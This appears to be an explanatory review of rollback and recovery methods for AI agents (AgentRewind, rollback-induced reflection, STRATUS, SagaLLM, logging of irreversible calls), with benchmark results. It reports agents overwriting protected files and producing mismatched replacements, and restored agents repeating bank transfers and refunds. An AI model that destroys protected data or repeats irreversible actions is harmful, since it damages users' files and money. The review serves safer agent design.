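Rewinding the conversation without also rewinding the files did much worse than not rewinding at all. The agent then plans its next steps for files that are no longer in the state it remembers. The café's agent has the same problem, because its memory was rewound but the supplier's inbox wasn't.

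In one task, the agent had to repair a program and list some image files without changing six deliberately damaged ones. An agent without rewinding ran a command with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. The agent then created damaged replacements, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, but it rewound to just before the command and recovered the original files without losing its repairs.

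The gain may be smaller on other work. MettleBench comes from the same team as AgentRewind, and its tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which favors a system that can. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, agents completed 83.1% of tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% without it. Most stuck runs also remained unfinished after rewinding. Of 50 failed runs, agents with AgentRewind finished 30%, compared with 8% for agents that tried again from where they were.

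### What an agent should remember after a rollback

The note about the failed attempt clearly helps, but it can also mislead by describing changes that the rollback undid. For example, an agent in a simulated house might find a key in a drawer, pick it up and then roll back to before it opened the drawer. A note that the key is in the drawer would still be useful, but a note that the agent has the key would now be false.

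*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces rollback-induced reflection, a method based on this distinction. The method's memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes only from the restored checkpoint.

The method also gives the agent only partial control over rollbacks. The agent can request one, but this only triggers a review by a separate call to the same model. Reviews also run on a schedule, sooner if the last one found signs of trouble. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the model first identifies the stretch of work that probably caused the failure. It then looks within that stretch for the latest checkpoint that would remove the obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible.

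Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web and file tools. Compared with having no recovery method, it raised average success from 39.2% to 47.0% with the weakest of three models and from 71.9% to 76.5% with the strongest. It beat the best rival method by 3 to 7 percentage points on average. On the tool questions, however, the strongest model did slightly better with a rival method in which the agent reflects on its mistakes but restores nothing.

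Rolling back more often didn't help. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for the new method. With two of the three models, GA-Rollback had a lower average success rate than an agent with no recovery method. In the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the success rate was 70.5% when the agent only kept the lessons, 69.4% when it only restored, and 76.8% when it did both.

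Neither AgentRewind nor the system built by Yu and colleagues can take back a sent e-mail. Yu and colleagues criticise AgentRewind for relying mainly on the agent to notice that it is stuck, but they didn't test the two systems against each other. When only the agent could trigger reviews in their own system, success fell to 73.4%, so scheduled reviews seem to add a little.

### STRATUS

A live cloud service runs on many machines and has customers using it, so an agent repairing it can't simply restore a folder. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan et al., 2025) describes a repair system with separate agents to detect failures, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can make changes, and never at the same time.

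STRATUS judges each repair by a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. The repair agent records the starting state and runs up to 20 commands. If the score is the same or lower afterward, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them all. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the score returns to 15.

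STRATUS puts each command on a stack, together with the part of the system it changes and that part's earlier state. The undo agent works through the stack from the newest command to the oldest. It relies on Kubernetes, a widely used program for running cloud services, which can restore a component to a recorded configuration. STRATUS rejects commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

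STRATUS stops when the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and all components are healthy. If a repair fails these checks, it tries another, up to nine times.

With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, while the best rival agent solved six. STRATUS solved only two when it had one attempt per problem, and three when it had several attempts but no undo between them. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the large difference between three and nine suggests that a failed repair often makes the next one harder.

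On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. This result is less impressive because in eight problems STRATUS took advantage of an artificial fault that disappeared when it restarted the affected component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real fault, such as a wrong setting or a broken disk, might survive a restart.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after a completed repair attempt is never higher than at the start, but the proof assumes that every undo is perfect. They accept that this is hard to achieve when a program keeps its own data or has interacted with outside parties. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm done during an attempt. While the score stood at 30, customers may have seen errors or lost orders, and returning it to 15 doesn't restore those orders. The score can also miss harm. A command that deleted old invoices nobody was using might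 trigger no alert, and STRATUS would keep the change unless its rules had blocked the command.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud systems, recommends making agents' actions reversible, but the only evidence it cites for this is STRATUS.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. In a saga, each completed step has a matching action that compensates for it. SagaLLM keeps three kinds of record outside the model's conversation: the data the agents are working on, a log of each operation and its compensating action, and a map of which operations depend on which. In the main example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne in five steps: the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, SagaLLM cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel,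 then the flight out. If the dependency map shows that some bookings aren't affected, the agents can replan only part of the trip.

Separate checking agents decide whether a step has failed, for example because a price has risen above the budget. After a failure, the agents draw up a new plan, which the user must approve before they book anything.

SagaLLM also records each booking's cancellation policy and deadline, which an agent needs to judge whether compensation is still possible. An agent could use the same information to book the refundable hotel first and the non-refundable flight last.

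Chang and Geng used four scheduling problems, such as getting relatives home for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, but didn't test the cancellations. Several leading models dropped requirements when plans changed, for example by leaving a turkey unattended in the oven. Chang and Geng argue that SagaLLM's records prevent such mistakes, but report no success rates. The design for compensating actions is sensible, but the paper gives little evidence of how well it works.

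### A refund that happens twice

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause new harm if the agent loses its record of something it has already done in an outside system. Suppose a customer pays a shop $100 for an order, and one item worth $30 arrives broken. The shop's agent refunds $30 and marks the order as settled. The agent then crashes, and its software restores the last checkpoint, which was saved just before the refund.

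| | Before the refund | After the refund | After the restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's conversation | Refund still to do | Refund done | Refund still to do |
| Shop's order file | Open | Settled | Open |
| Payment processor | Nothing refunded | $30 refunded | $30 refunded |

The agent sees an open order and an unhappy customer, so it refunds another $30. The processor may accept this because the $60 total is still less than the customer paid.

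An idempotency key would prevent the second refund if the agent sent the same key again. But Zheng and colleagues point out that after a restore, a language model may write a slightly different request, with a new key or reference number, even with its randomness set to zero. In their tests with a simulated bank, the software restored the agent to a point before a completed transfer in 10 trials, and the agent repeated the transfer every time. It made no duplicate transfers in 10 trials without a restore.

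They also found user reports or warnings of related problems, including repeated e-mails and charges, in all 12 frameworks they surveyed. These reports don't show how often the problems occur. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) later tested five frameworks more systematically and offers a fix for the software that saves and loads checkpoints.

Zheng and colleagues propose placing a program between the agent and its tools to log each irreversible call and its result. Restoring the agent to a checkpoint leaves this log unchanged. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. Suppose the agent refunded a customer $30 before the restore. If it requests the same refund again, the program returns the original receipt and sends nothing to the payment processor. If it requests $40 or names a different customer, the program blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier entry.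 The agent then has to state explicitly that it is starting a new course of action.

This would have prevented the double refund, and it would also show the café's agent the first coffee order. AgentRewind's notes could show the order too, but only if the model included it, whereas the log records every such call automatically.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested the log, and they warn that the comparing model could make mistakes. If two $30 items both arrived broken, it might treat the second refund as a repeat. The agent could also crash after the processor sends the money but before the program logs the result. As with an idempotency key, the program should save the request before sending it. If the agent then finds an entry without a result, it can check with the processor before trying again.

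### What the tests leave out

Research on agents has paid more attention to storing information than to recovering from mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It calls rollback "the rarest capability", meaning rollback of an agent's stored information and of the decisions based on it. Support for reversing effects on outside services is probably rarer still. The survey covers a selection of research, so it doesn't measure how many commercial products offer rollback.

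The published tests also leave out conditions that are common in real work, such as other people working at the same time. MettleBench gives the agent a folder to itself, and STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time. In a shared folder, restoring a checkpoint could erase a colleague's later edits, as Waghmare and Sufi's whole-file restores did. A test with a second person editing the same files would show how often this happens.

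The tests also don't cover expired recovery windows. Suppose an agent deletes a file from Google Cloud Storage, and the user rewinds Claude Code ten days later. The checkpoint still exists because Claude Code keeps it for 30 days, but Google keeps deleted files for only seven days by default, so the file is gone. The restored conversation may still describe the file as available, and the agent could rely on it.

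Finally, the agent in these tests usually learns that something is wrong. MettleBench identifies a failed requirement after each submission, and STRATUS starts from an alert. But a customer who receives $60 instead of $30 may never complain, and no alert goes off. The shop might find the mistake only when it compares its accounts with the processor's records, perhaps weeks after the agent's checkpoints have expired.
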